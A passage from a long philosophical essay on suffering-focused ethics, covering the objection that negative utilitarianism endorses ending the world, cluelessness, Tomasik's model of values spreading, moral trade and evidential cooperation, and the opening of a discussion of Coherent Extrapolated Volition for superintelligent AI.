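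Knutsson's reply is a good one to a traditional utilitarian, who can't reject one view for recommending mass killing while holding another that does the same. She could say that the killing she recommends at least leaves someone to enjoy the result, but the people killed still don't benefit. The reply doesn't work against someone who thinks killing is wrong regardless of its consequences, since that person can reject both views.

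People who hold several moral principles can still give Knutsson and Vinding's earlier reply that destroying the world can be wrong on other grounds. Häyry introduced his two basic needs partly to avoid implying a duty to end all sentient life.

Other replies are practical. Gloor says that people with downside-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction, and that nobody should sabotage the efforts of people with other values. DiGiovanni argues against any attempt to raise that risk, especially by violence, because it could cause a catastrophe that leaves survivors in a crueller world, and because it would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. Both also appeal to moral uncertainty and to the benefits of cooperating with people with other values.

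These are strong reasons against anything a real person could do, but they don't apply to an imaginary button that is certain to work. A strict negative utilitarian has to press it. If the thought horrifies her and she is a subjectivist, she can conclude that minimising suffering was never quite her goal. If she is a realist, she can treat her horror as evidence that the theory is false, but then she has to explain why she doesn't also trust other people's horror at an empty universe.

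### Acting without knowing the distant effects

DiGiovanni has since questioned whether we can compare the long-term effects of our actions at all. Suppose a new law could change the chance of the terrible future by anything from −0.1 to +0.1 percentage points, and we have no basis for preferring any figure in that range. The law could then change expected suffering by anything from −0.995 to +0.995 units. If we knew that the two extremes were equally likely, the average would be zero, but we don't know that. We are *clueless* if we can't say whether the law does more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of each. If this is true of everything we do, the premise that we can make s-risks less likely no longer supports any particular action.

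In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding doubts that we are this ignorant but asks what would follow if we were. In a preceding essay, he imagines someone who is 95% confident that all consequences count and 5% confident that only those we can realistically assess count. If she is clueless, only the second view gives her any guidance, so she can follow it. In one of his illustrative models, nearly all the value she can influence lies within the next 700 years, and in another within the next 10,000.

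Vinding supports the narrower view with the principle that we can only be obliged to do what we are able to do. If we can't deliberately shape the very distant future, we can't have a duty to. But someone who is 95% confident that all consequences count may still be uneasy about ignoring most of them, because she thinks they matter enormously even though she can't tell whether they are good or bad on balance.

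Vinding's more recent answer doesn't rely on consequences alone. A compassionate general who could immediately stop his soldiers from torturing people on a large scale would do so, even if he had no idea how this would affect the distant future. Vinding treats virtue as a fallback for cases in which other moral views give no guidance. Virtue can also support being effective, because it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10, even if we don't know what else will follow.

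A critic could ask why a virtuous person would ignore the distant victims of her actions. If compassion should extend to everyone she might affect, she is clueless about what compassion requires too. Vinding can answer that we don't think less of the general for failing to calculate the effects of his order over the next million years, but we would think much less of him if he let the torture go on because he couldn't calculate them.

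Vinding's answer supports reducing suffering more strongly than it supports prioritising s-risks. The general can see the people he is helping, and a donor can check a charity's record of preventing suffering, but nobody has a record of preventing s-risks. A virtuous person might still work on them out of concern for beings who can't speak for themselves. But to choose that work over helping the chickens, she would need some reason to think it is likely to help, which she lacks if she is clueless about the distant future.

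## Spreading values when no values are objectively correct

Someone who can't foresee the far future well enough to prevent a particular s-risk might instead try to increase the number of people who would want to prevent one. Effective altruists call this values spreading or moral advocacy. The EA Forum's *Moral advocacy* entry defines it as promoting moral values "considered to be beneficial", but doesn't specify by whom.

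Subjectivists seem at first to have more reason than realists to spread their values. If suffering is objectively bad, people may come to see that as they learn to think better. Otherwise, concern for suffering will spread only if somebody promotes it or it happens to suit people's circumstances. Tomasik made a similar argument in an April 2013 essay, which claimed that spreading values often does more good than reducing the risk of extinction. He wrote that organisms have to become more intelligent to survive, but that no similar pressure pushes them towards the things he cares about.

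People already agree about a great deal, and a realist might cite this in reply. The research group Forethought argues in *Convergence and Compromise* that this agreement is weak evidence that values will converge, because the goods people agree on, such as health, wealth and autonomy, are useful for many different goals. People who agree on these goods may still disagree widely about how to use a galaxy.

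### Tomasik's model

The essay argues on behalf of Bob, an imaginary man who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible. His ideal is *utilitronium*, matter arranged to produce the most happiness it can. Most people find this boring or even dystopian, so a future they shape would be worth very little to Bob.

Let $N$ be the number of people competing to shape the future, $U$ the number of them who share Bob's values, and $P$ the probability that humans colonise space. To Bob, a future full of utilitronium is worth 1, an empty universe is worth 0, and a future that other people shape is worth $E$, a small positive number. If each of the $N$ people has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, or gets an equal share of the resources, the expected value of the future is

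$$P\left[\frac{U}{N}+\left(1-\frac{U}{N}\right)E\right]\approx P\left(\frac{U}{N}+E\right).$$

Bob can work against extinction, raising $P$ by a percentage $X$, or he can win people over, raising $U$ by a percentage $Y$. The gains are roughly

$$\text{preventing extinction: } X\,P\left(\frac{U}{N}+E\right),\qquad \text{advocacy: } Y\,P\,\frac{U}{N}.$$

$P$ cancels out when we compare them, and advocacy does more good if

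$$Y>X\left(1+\frac{E}{U/N}\right).$$

Suppose 5,000 out of 500 million people share Bob's values, so that $U/N$ is 0.00001, and suppose $E$ is 0.0001. Then $Y$ must be more than 11 times $X$. Tomasik thought a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to achieve an $X$ of 0.1%. A similar advocacy organisation would therefore need to increase the number of supporters by more than 1.1%, or 55 people. He thought increases of 1%, 5% or 10% were plausible. If there were already 50 million supporters, even 50,000 converts would increase the number by only 0.1%, and advocacy would have no advantage.

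Each convert adds about $P/N$ to the expected value however many supporters there already are, although the percentages make converts look more valuable when supporters are rare. Rarity favours advocacy mainly because survival is worth less to Bob when few of the survivors want what he wants, though it may also mean that the most persuadable people haven't heard the idea yet. Tomasik also describes $X$ as a cut in extinction risk, but in his formula $P$ itself must rise by $X$. If $P$ is 0.9, halving the risk of failure raises $P$ by less than 6%.

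Forethought's *Better Futures* makes a later argument of the same kind, multiplying the chance of survival by the share of possible value that survivors would achieve. If we have a 99% chance of surviving but would achieve only 1% of the possible value, we lose $0.99\times0.99$ of that value by failing to flourish and only $0.01\times0.01$ by failing to survive. The first loss is 9,801 times as large as the second. This comparison shows how much there is to gain from a better future, but not whether advocacy can achieve any of that gain.

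### The same model for someone who wants less suffering

Tomasik doesn't share Bob's goal. In *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, a message board thread about the essay, he wrote that he was "not actually out to sell the idea" and was more concerned about preventing awful experiences. He also had mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because colonising space might cause astronomical suffering.

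The model looks quite different from his side. Suppose that an empty universe is still worth 0, that a future shaped by other people contains suffering worth $-D$, and that one shaped by suffering reducers contains none. The expected value is then

$$-P\left(1-\frac{U}{N}\right)D.$$

Raising $P$ now makes things worse, so advocacy is better than preventing extinction however few people it converts. A harder test is to compare advocacy with work that reduces suffering in the futures other people shape. If such work cuts $D$ by a fraction $Z$, it is worth about $Z\,P\,D$, while advocacy is worth $Y\,P\,D\,U/N$. With Bob's figure for $U/N$, a 10% increase in supporters does only as much good as cutting $D$ by one part in a million. This is because Bob's converts can make only their own small share of the future wonderful, and a suffering reducer worries mostly about the rest.

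Advocacy is promising for her only if converts can have disproportionate influence. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Baumann gives a reason to think they can. People care fairly little about farm animals, yet even that has led to basic welfare laws and stunning before slaughter, which prevent a large part of the suffering. A minority might get similarly modest precautions adopted in a civilisation that mostly cares about other things. Baumann admits that factory farming is still horrific, so this kind of influence has limits.

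### Whether converts today change the future

Tomasik notes that $U/N$ is the fraction of supporters in the far future, which may differ from the fraction today. Converts may change their minds, fail to pass on their values or provoke opponents. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it far-fetched that anyone could change social values in the long term. Elsewhere, in a passage that the effective altruist Michael Dickens quotes, Christiano estimated that convincing another 10% of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on future values.

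If only a tenth of the effect survives, the threshold in Bob's case rises from $11X$ to $110X$. An organisation that improved the odds of survival by 0.1% would then do more good than one that increased the number of supporters by 10%, Tomasik's highest guess.

Dickens gave his entire donations budget for 2014 to an animal charity, when he generally accepted Tomasik's argument. He later came to favour preventing extinction, though without much confidence. He found no obvious flaw in the model but pointed out that its inputs come from the reader's intuition. He thought advocacy was less urgent because values seem to be improving anyway, while civilisation has perhaps a 20% chance of collapsing within a century. If we survive, we also have more time to improve our values.

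That last point fails if some group locks in its values before the improvement happens. Tomasik had already raised this possibility, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values and institutions might be locked in this century, shaping civilisation indefinitely. When a commenter told Dickens that an advanced AI would most likely serve particular values or groups, he replied that in many hours of thinking about the future he hadn't considered this very likely. A lock-in would make early advocacy more urgent, but it would also preserve bad values. Tomasik didn't know whether he wanted humanity to preserve its goals, because he couldn't tell whether a human future would contain more suffering than an alien one.

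Baumann has a better answer to the worry that values will revert. New altruists can do something useful in the coming decades, such as shaping a technology, even if later generations drop their values. He adds that advocacy doesn't require detailed predictions about the future. It does assume that better values lead to better actions, and he mentions a possible exception. Many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, which someone worried about wild animal suffering may think makes things worse.

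It matters which values people spread. Baumann's candidates include concern for all sentient beings, consequentialism, suffering-focused ethics and the idea that s-risks deserve attention. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* tentatively argues that widening people's moral concern should take priority over working to prevent extinction. A commenter on that essay suggested that if the creators of AI are the people who matter, "Start a petting zoo at Deepmind" looks like a better plan than abolishing factory farming.

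Backlash is another danger. The Westboro Baptist Church's campaign against gay people may have produced more gay rights activists. Baumann expects less opposition to compassionate values, because people who merely disagree with an idea rarely campaign for its exact opposite. He also wrote in 2017 that there was no movement against effective altruism at the time. But advocates who say that an empty world would be best can expect more hostility than advocates of kindness to pigs.

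The evidence that advocacy works is thin. Baumann cites the influence of Peter Singer and Tomasik, and says that differences in values between communities such as LessWrong and the German-speaking effective altruists are often due to a few key individuals. But Singer and Tomasik come to mind because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the advocates who persuaded no one. The rise of democracy and feminism shows that values can change a great deal, though it is hard to say how much advocates contributed. Their role in the abolition of slavery is also uncertain, since industrialisation may have made slavery less useful.

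Animal charities can try to measure whether people eat less meat after seeing a leaflet, though Dickens says even this is tricky. He found little evidence that leaflet readers come to care more about animals, let alone that they pass the concern on. Tomasik's own impression that moral views hardly change after about age 25 also suggests that large values of $Y$ are hard to achieve, except perhaps among students.

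### Why Tomasik partly changed his mind

Christiano's main objection was that changing long-term values wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. In Baumann's summary of the argument, spreading values is often zero-sum because other groups respond by spreading opposing values, so nothing changes overall. Christiano also seems to care about other people's values for their own sake. On his blog, *Rational Altruist*, he wrote that the golden rule captures most of his moral intuitions, and *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes him as "strongly inclined to give some weight to others' preferences" where they would differ from his after reflection.

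Suppose, for example, that one movement gives priority to suffering and another, equally large, wants to fill space with happy people. Each can pay for either a campaign or a project they both value, such as preventing a war. A campaign gives 10 points to the movement that runs it and takes 10 from the other. A project gives each movement 6 points. The table shows the first movement's score.

| First movement's choice | Other movement campaigns | Other movement funds a project |
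|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0 | 16 |
| Project | −4 | 12 |

Each movement scores higher by campaigning, whatever the other does. Both therefore campaign and score 0, when each would have scored 12 if neither had campaigned. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which campaigning is defecting.

Tomasik replied to a version of this objection in the original essay. He said that most people will go on trying to prevent extinction for ordinary reasons, and that one person's decision has little effect on what people with other values do. Even if nine friends followed Bob's example and promoted their own pet values, he argued, advocacy might still be effective enough to make up for the loss. In a later note, he disagreed with the essay insofar as it encourages defection in prisoner's dilemmas. He had at first resisted Christiano's arguments, but came to think compromise had more strategic value than he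 had realised.

This change of mind did not require him to become a realist, because a subjectivist who cares only about suffering can still see that 12 is more than 0. How such groups might reach and keep a compromise is a separate question.

Baumann thinks the zero-sum argument overstates how much values conflict. Values are almost never exact opposites, and nobody wants to minimise total welfare. If an egoist becomes an effective altruist, hardly anyone loses. But one of his readers objected that advocacy for reducing s-risks mostly redirects people who are already altruistic. The reader seems right. A donor who moves her money from preventing extinction to reducing s-risks takes it away from people who want humanity to survive, and she may now think that what they want is harmful.

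### Helping people reflect or pushing one's own values

In his note, Tomasik makes an exception for helping people discover what they really care about through arguments and thought experiments. He thinks everyone should welcome this, but that campaigning purely for one's own values wastes resources. Baumann similarly separates the part of advocacy that leads people towards what they would endorse on reflection from the part that merely promotes the advocate's view.

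A subjectivist can draw this line by what the listener already cares about. If a man who hates cruelty learns how farmers treat hens, he may stop buying eggs and be grateful to whoever told him. If he learns that the film that convinced him was fake, he will be angry. *Advocating for factual advocacy* boldly claims that philosophical arguments also persuade people through facts. On this account, Singer's comparison between ignoring a drowning child and failing to give to charity works because it reveals how cheaply we can save a life. But a reader who compares a week of torture with forty years of bliss learns no such fact.

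In the message board thread, a user called Hedonic Treader suggested that, since most people dislike the idea of utilitronium, advocates should avoid the word and describe simulated human minds that enjoy entertainment and sex. Hedonic Treader admitted that this isn't utilitronium, only the closest thing that would appeal to normal people. Someone persuaded this way may feel cheated when she learns what the advocate really wants to build.

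One test is whether the listener would still endorse her new values if she knew exactly how the advocate had changed them. The fake film fails this test, but some kinds of manipulation pass because they also change how she judges her values. This problem affects an argument by Dickens, who claimed that if we could feel happiness as intense as the worst suffering, we should accept one second of extreme suffering in exchange for two seconds of extreme happiness. A commenter replied that if we could modify people to recognise how amazing paperclips are, they should accept the same suffering for two paperclips.

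Dickens answered that his modification gives people a new experience and lets their preferences change in response, while the other modification changes their preferences directly. The commenter then imagined people who grow up in a culture that values paperclips and who meet a Great Paperclip in the Sky that tells them paperclips are the meaning of life. They come to love paperclips through experience, and they might well endorse the way it happened. As the commenter granted, Dickens's distinction still has some value, but it doesn't separate education from indoctrination.

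Requiring that the listener's earlier self would approve as well doesn't help if she had no settled view. Baumann grants that the values people endorse after reflection often depend on which ones they encountered first, or on what people they respect believe. Suppose a student would give priority to suffering if she read Gloor first, but would become a classical utilitarian if she read Hewitt first. She has no hidden view to discover, so whoever gives her only one of them to read is partly choosing her values.

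Lending her both would be fairer. Baumann's reader similarly proposed that writers stop explaining why people should care about s-risks and instead publish arguments for and against caring about them, then ask what they have missed on either side. The reader didn't recommend this in every case, and thought a black person in the 19th century had no reason to write careful arguments for and against racism. Even a balanced article has to put one side first. A subjectivist can therefore condemn lies and concealment by the listener's own standards, but those standards give less guidance when the listener has never thought about population ethics, and such listeners are often the easiest to persuade.

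She also needs a reason not to manipulate people. If reducing suffering is her only goal, her reasons are that manipulation may backfire and that other groups will stop trusting her. Respecting other people's life goals, as Gloor does, would give her a more direct reason.

### What a realist advocate can say

As a realist, Vinding can tell indifferent people that they are overlooking a fact. Persuasion then looks more like teaching, and he can say that people should end up believing what is true, whichever book they read first. But realism doesn't rule out manipulation. If preventing extreme suffering really is more important than anything else, deceiving people into working on it might be objectively right. A realist who objects to that needs a separate principle of honesty, as a subjectivist does.

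Realists do have a clearer reason to be cautious. Dickens, who is fairly confident that a form of utilitarianism is true, thinks he has reflected on his values more carefully than perhaps 99.9% of people. That still leaves about seven million who have reflected as carefully, and many of them disagree with him. He concludes that we should spread values only if we are highly confident in them. *The Philosopher as Moral Activist* (2020) likewise asks philosophers to consider what harm their ideas could do if wrong. Disagreement alone doesn't show a subjectivist that she is wrong, but she may expect, as Dickens does of himself, that more information would change some of her values. If it did, she would have converted people to a view she no longer holds.

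Another commenter presented Dickens with a dilemma. If advocates rely on rational discussion, they can wait until humanity has escaped death and economic pressure and has plenty of time to talk. If they rely on anything else, it isn't clear in what sense their values are correct, and the commenter would regard their advocacy as evil and fight it. Waiting could be a mistake for realists and subjectivists alike if values might be locked in before then. A subjectivist isn't troubled by the charge that her values aren't correct, because she never claimed they were, but she still faces the commenter's opposition.

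Anti-realists can also advocate without claiming any moral authority. *Change of Focus for Effective Advocacy* (2026), by a writer on vegan advocacy who thinks there are no objective values, argues that on reflection we would prefer the consequences of not believing in objective values. Young and Durwin's finding that a realist prompt increased donations is evidence against this, but only about the effect of a brief prompt. The argument that persuaded an advocate, whether realist or anti-realist, may persuade few others. *Effective altruism in a non-ideal world* suggests that careful utilitarian reasoning works on people who already have a cosmopolitan outlook and are willing to follow complicated arguments. With everyone else, an advocate has to start from what they value and may have to offer them something they want.

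## Cooperating with people who hold other values

When persuasion fails, people with different values can still make a deal. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that they usually do better by dividing the future than by fighting for all of it. In his main example, animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild, even if most habitats are lost, while deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a race to build an AI that will let the winner decide. If total victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

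But the ecologists may care more about keeping every species than about the number of termites, and some might accept lifelike robots in place of prey animals. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. If this outcome is worth 60 to each side, both should prefer it to the race, even if neither cares about what the other wants. Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonisation, but he is willing to let others pursue it and hopes they will maintain safeguards against suffering in return.

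### What a weak side can expect

Suffering reducers are much weaker than the welfarists in this example. Suppose they have a 10% chance of winning a conflict, and score each side's ideal outcome as 1 and its rival's victory as 0. Conflict then has an expected value of 0.1 for the suffering reducers and 0.9 for their rivals, ignoring any losses from the fighting itself. Now suppose the rivals settle space but prevent the suffering they can prevent with little sacrifice, for example by replacing algorithms that cause pain with slightly slower ones that don't. The rivals might then get 0.95 and the suffering reducers more than 0.5.

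| Outcome | Worth to suffering reducers | Worth to rivals | Product of the gains over conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Settlement with cheap precautions | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Settlement with token precautions | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045 |

Both sides prefer either deal to conflict, but they disagree about which deal is better. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which here is the cheap precautions. Tomasik applies Nash's rule to a contest in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, and gets a deal worth about 88 to the ecologists and 34 to the welfarists. The stronger side doesn't have to follow the rule, though. If the rivals offer token precautions and refuse to discuss anything else, the suffering reducers are still better off accepting.

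Power therefore strongly influences the terms. Tomasik admits that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way around it. A pig can't win a race to build AI, so its interests count in the bargain only if someone with power cares about them. He also warns against settling too early, though holding out is risky too. Groupon refused Google's $5.75 billion offer in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later, but a founder who sells too soon can also lose out. Since Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals could grow a great deal, he wouldn't give up much for small concessions now.

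### When compromise fails

Some agents would rather gamble than compromise. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to her as all of it, so she will prefer a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Risk-neutral agents also gain nothing from a deal if their goals don't overlap at all. For example, a paperclip maximiser with a two-thirds chance of beating a staple maximiser expects exactly as much from fighting as from taking two thirds of the universe. The two could gain from a deal if somebody invented a staple with room for a paperclip inside.

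Suffering reducers are well placed to make deals because they don't need to fill galaxies with anything. They mostly want other people to leave suffering out of what they create, and those people may have to give up little to do so. But the two sides also have to agree roughly on each side's chance of winning without a deal. If the suffering reducers wrongly believe they have a 70% chance, they will turn down a deal that gets them 60% of what winning would.

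Enforcement is harder, because once the suffering reducers have stood down and their rivals control space, the rivals can save money by dropping the precautions. Tomasik estimates that representatives from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, and the decisions would take as long to travel back. A galaxy that had broken the agreement could destroy the inspectors. He suggests reaching a compromise before anyone leaves Earth and sending the same agreed mixture of goals everywhere, though he doubts that complex AI systems would keep their goals for billions of years. Groups on Earth are in a better position because they deal with each other repeatedly. Each can help first, then withdraw its help for a while if the others don't reciprocate.

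### Victoria, Paul and moral trade

Individuals can make such deals too. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. For a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

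People can trade even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the donations would cancel each other out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign spends money twice as effectively as the other. To Rebecca, the two political donations would then have the same effect as giving $500 to her campaign alone, so she should agree if she thinks a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to her campaign.

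Paul can ask for Victoria's donation receipts, and each could deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement. But no receipt can show that Victoria wouldn't have given the money anyway, or that Paul would have gone on eating meat. They have to trust each other about what they would have done without the agreement, and Ord thinks this is a big problem because even Paul may not know what he would have done. Someone might also start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

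Pelc reports two survey experiments on Americans in an early draft, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and met Taylor, who was about to give $100 to the opposing cause. They could agree that both would give to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. Of those asked about Democratic and Republican causes, 86% accepted, as did 73% of those asked about pro-choice and pro-life organisations. Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive by surveying 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign and offering public parks instead of a children's hospital, but 83% still accepted.

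The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to give up a real donation. Strong partisans, who are more likely to have a donation to trade, accepted less often than moderates (78% compared with 88%). In the survey about Taylor, a quarter of participants said their main concern was that Taylor might not keep the deal, while about 16% objected to making deals over political or moral beliefs. People became less willing after reading that members of Congress trade votes, although Pelc had expected the opposite. Such deals are rare in practice. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match Democratic and Republican donations and send the money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord suspects election law was the problem, whereas Pelc blames a lack of funds.

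### Cooperation without contact

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed a kind of cooperation that requires no contact or enforcement. In a simple example, a woman faces a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself in another room. Her choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, but because they reason alike, the copy will almost certainly do what she does. According to *evidential decision theory*, we should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If she cooperates, she can expect the copy has cooperated too, so on this theory she should cooperate.

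Oesterheld applied this reasoning to civilisations too far apart ever to meet. In a large enough universe, a great many agents may reason about cooperation much as we do but want different things. Suppose 1,000 such agents want to reduce suffering and 9,000 have other goals that are worth nothing to the suffering reducers. Each can pursue only her own goal, which is worth 1 to everyone who shares it, or choose a compromise worth 0.4 to everybody. If they all choose alike, a suffering reducer can expect the following totals by her own values:

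$$\text{own goal: } 1000\times 1=1000,\qquad \text{compromise: } 10{,}000\times 0.4=4000.$$

She therefore has a selfish-looking reason to help agents who will never know that she exists.

The calculation depends heavily on assuming that agents with different values reason alike. Suppose her choice still determines what the other suffering reducers do, but makes the remaining 9,000 agents only 10 percentage points more likely to compromise. Compromise then gives her $1000\times0.4+9000\times0.1\times0.4=760$ units, which is less than 1,000. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that even a correlation of 1% could matter if there are enough potential partners. But its authors disagree about how closely agents' values are tied to the way they make decisions, and nobody has observed any of these agents.

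Many philosophers reject this reasoning because they think we should choose actions for their effects. On that view, the woman should defect against her copy, and we have no reason to compromise with a civilisation we can't affect. The argument also requires her to care about what happens in that civilisation. The forum essay *implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* states this assumption and describes itself as speculative. Most suffering reducers probably would care, since they think suffering matters wherever it occurs. But they don't know what the distant agents want, and future people may be better able to find out.

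### Why realists and subjectivists cooperate

Tomasik distinguishes disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If Alice thinks there are 180 countries and Bob thinks there are 210, each should treat the other's belief as evidence and move towards it. If Alice wants to preserve ecosystems and Bob wants to prevent suffering, they may agree on every fact and still want different things. A subjectivist has no moral fact to appeal to in such a disagreement, so she can only bargain, fight or try to change what the other person wants. Even if she is completely sure of her own values, she can prefer an outcome worth 0.6 by those values to one worth 0.1.

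A realist can think of the dispute over ecosystems as more like the dispute over countries. She may be wrong about it, so she has a reason to leave her rival some influence even if she could take all of it. This reason weakens as she becomes more confident. A realist who is nearly certain that extreme suffering outweighs everything else might accept a deal that leaves some of that suffering in place, but only if she can't get a better one.

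Ord points out that moral trade is possible whether or not moral realism is true. Children swap lunches because they like different foods, and investors trade shares because they have different beliefs about future prices. But if realism is true, a moral trade could please both people and still make the world worse according to the correct moral view. Ord thinks this is unlikely because our moral views probably cluster near the truth. This won't reassure a realist who thinks the truth is suffering-focused, because she thinks most people's views cluster elsewhere.

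Reputation gives both of them another reason to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) argues that we should help groups with other values when we give up little by doing so, unless they prove uncooperative, even if we don't care about their values at all. But concern for reputation doesn't explain why anyone should keep a promise when nobody will find out. Ord notes that in such cases, under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break an unenforceable deal if breaking it would do more good.

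Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself is a more reliable partner than a strict negative utilitarian, so she can make deals that the negative utilitarian can't. The negative utilitarian may sincerely intend to keep her word, but her rivals know that her theory will recommend breaking it once they have done their part. She needs a way to bind herself to her promises, or a separate principle of decency, such as Gloor's respect for other people's life goals, which realists and subjectivists can both adopt.

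### Does a minority cooperate only while it is weak?

Suffering reducers have an interest in recommending compromise, since they would probably lose a fight. If their chance of winning rose from 10% to 90%, conflict would be worth 0.9 to them, and they would reject the deal worth 0.6 that they had once welcomed. An agreement based only on the balance of power may not survive when that balance changes. John Rawls, whom Ord cites, called this sort of instrumental agreement a *modus vivendi*, in contrast to an agreement that people accept "for the right reasons".

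The suffering reducers would still have a reason to make a new deal. They might let their former rivals fill a few galaxies with happy people, under strict precautions, if this was worth 0.95 to them and 0.6 to the rivals. By then the rivals could expect only 0.1 from conflict, so both sides would gain. A group that grows stronger can demand better terms, but it loses the strategic reason to compromise only if it becomes certain to win. The same is true of the majority, so this is hardly a fault specific to minorities.

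Pelc makes a related point about moral trade in general. Victoria would rather Paul cared about animals than have to pay him to stop eating them. It is therefore unsurprising if suffering reducers hope one day to have no need for compromise. Whether they would honour agreements after gaining power matters more. They could make a promise to do so more credible by supporting institutions now that would protect other people's values even if suffering reducers came to power.

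A minority that can't win is in a much worse position. Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who believes that black people deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. A compromise weighted by power would be more than 99% against slavery, and the other side might offer Joe a couple of shirts for letting them try to persuade him. Most readers will feel Joe deserves no more, but a majority could use the same rule to offer suffering reducers just as little, because the rule depends only on how much power people have.

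Someone who is certain to win still has the other reasons to cooperate. She may have made a promise, think she could be wrong, or respect other people's plans for their lives. If she accepts Oesterheld's argument, she also has reason to cooperate with agents elsewhere whose choices resemble hers, even if she has absolute power on Earth. Forethought says that a world dictator could therefore have a strong reason to fund things that many distant agents value.

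### When values do not converge

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives two reasons to doubt that humanity will come to agree on the best future. If realism is true, the correct moral view may seem so strange that people who learn it don't want to follow it. If subjectivism is true, people make too many choices as they reflect for their views to be likely to converge. Even two classical utilitarians may disagree about which experiences contain the most happiness, so that each regards the other's ideal future as nearly worthless.

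Forethought therefore puts more hope in a future where some people aim at what is good and trade with everyone else. Most people might be content with a pleasant society spread across the Milky Way, leaving the other galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. But this trade works only because one side is easy to satisfy. If both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes, they may have little to trade. Similar values don't guarantee a good deal either. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both want to spend resources on worship but worship different gods, so either of them would gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

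Forethought thinks we should act mainly on the assumption that many people's values will converge. In a world where nobody else's values ever come close to ours, the best strategy might be to seek power. But if someone in that world started with a billionth of all power and increased it a hundredfold, the future would still have only about a millionth of the value it would have if she had all the power. She could probably do more in a world where many people's values do converge, by making that future slightly more likely to go well.

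This argument is less convincing for suffering reducers. They may have more at stake if values don't converge, because people who don't share their concern could create enormous amounts of suffering. But that doesn't mean they should seek power. A suffering reducer with a ten-millionth of the world's power could do little alone, whereas an easy precaution that powerful people accept could protect a great many beings.

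In an example from Forethought's 2026 essay, a million people whose values partly overlap each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, so without an agreement they will all choose simulations. If they all switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gains a million galaxies of civilisations, which together are worth 1,000 times as much to her. The civilisations are a *moral public good*, meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons.

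Each person would still prefer to keep her simulations while the others pay. A contract that everyone must sign fails if one person refuses, while one that needs fewer signatures tempts people to leave the signing to others. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund what they collectively value. It adds that people today seem to spend a fairly fixed share of their money on such things, however much good each dollar does, and that coordination wouldn't increase that share.

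Preventing torture is a plausible moral public good, because nearly everyone objects to torture at least a little. If Forethought is right, a million people who each care slightly about preventing it may be enough, provided they can coordinate. This should encourage suffering reducers who have found it hard to make people care a great deal. It also gives them a reason to worry about any future in which a few people hold all the power.

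This kind of cooperation is impossible if values diverge completely, because there is no shared good to fund. If they diverge only partly, a minority may dislike what the others decide to fund. Forethought warns that downside-focused people could also suffer more from threats while gaining less from trade. Its examples of bad choices are punishing wrongdoers excessively, which it considers harmful, and turning large parts of space into nature preserves, which it considers worthless. A suffering reducer would probably agree about the punishment but might welcome the preserves if nothing lived in them.

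## Should AI follow humanity's extrapolated values?

People whose values conflict might still agree on a method for deciding what a very powerful AI should do, as long as nobody knows yet what the method will recommend. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought longer. A suffering reducer has to ask whether this method would protect the beings she worries about.

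### What CEV extrapolates, and from whom

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI would model each person's mind and work out what she would want after four changes:

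- She knows more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes.
- She thinks faster, so she sees better ways of getting what she wants.
- She is more the person she wishes she were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred and would later be horrified at himself, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.
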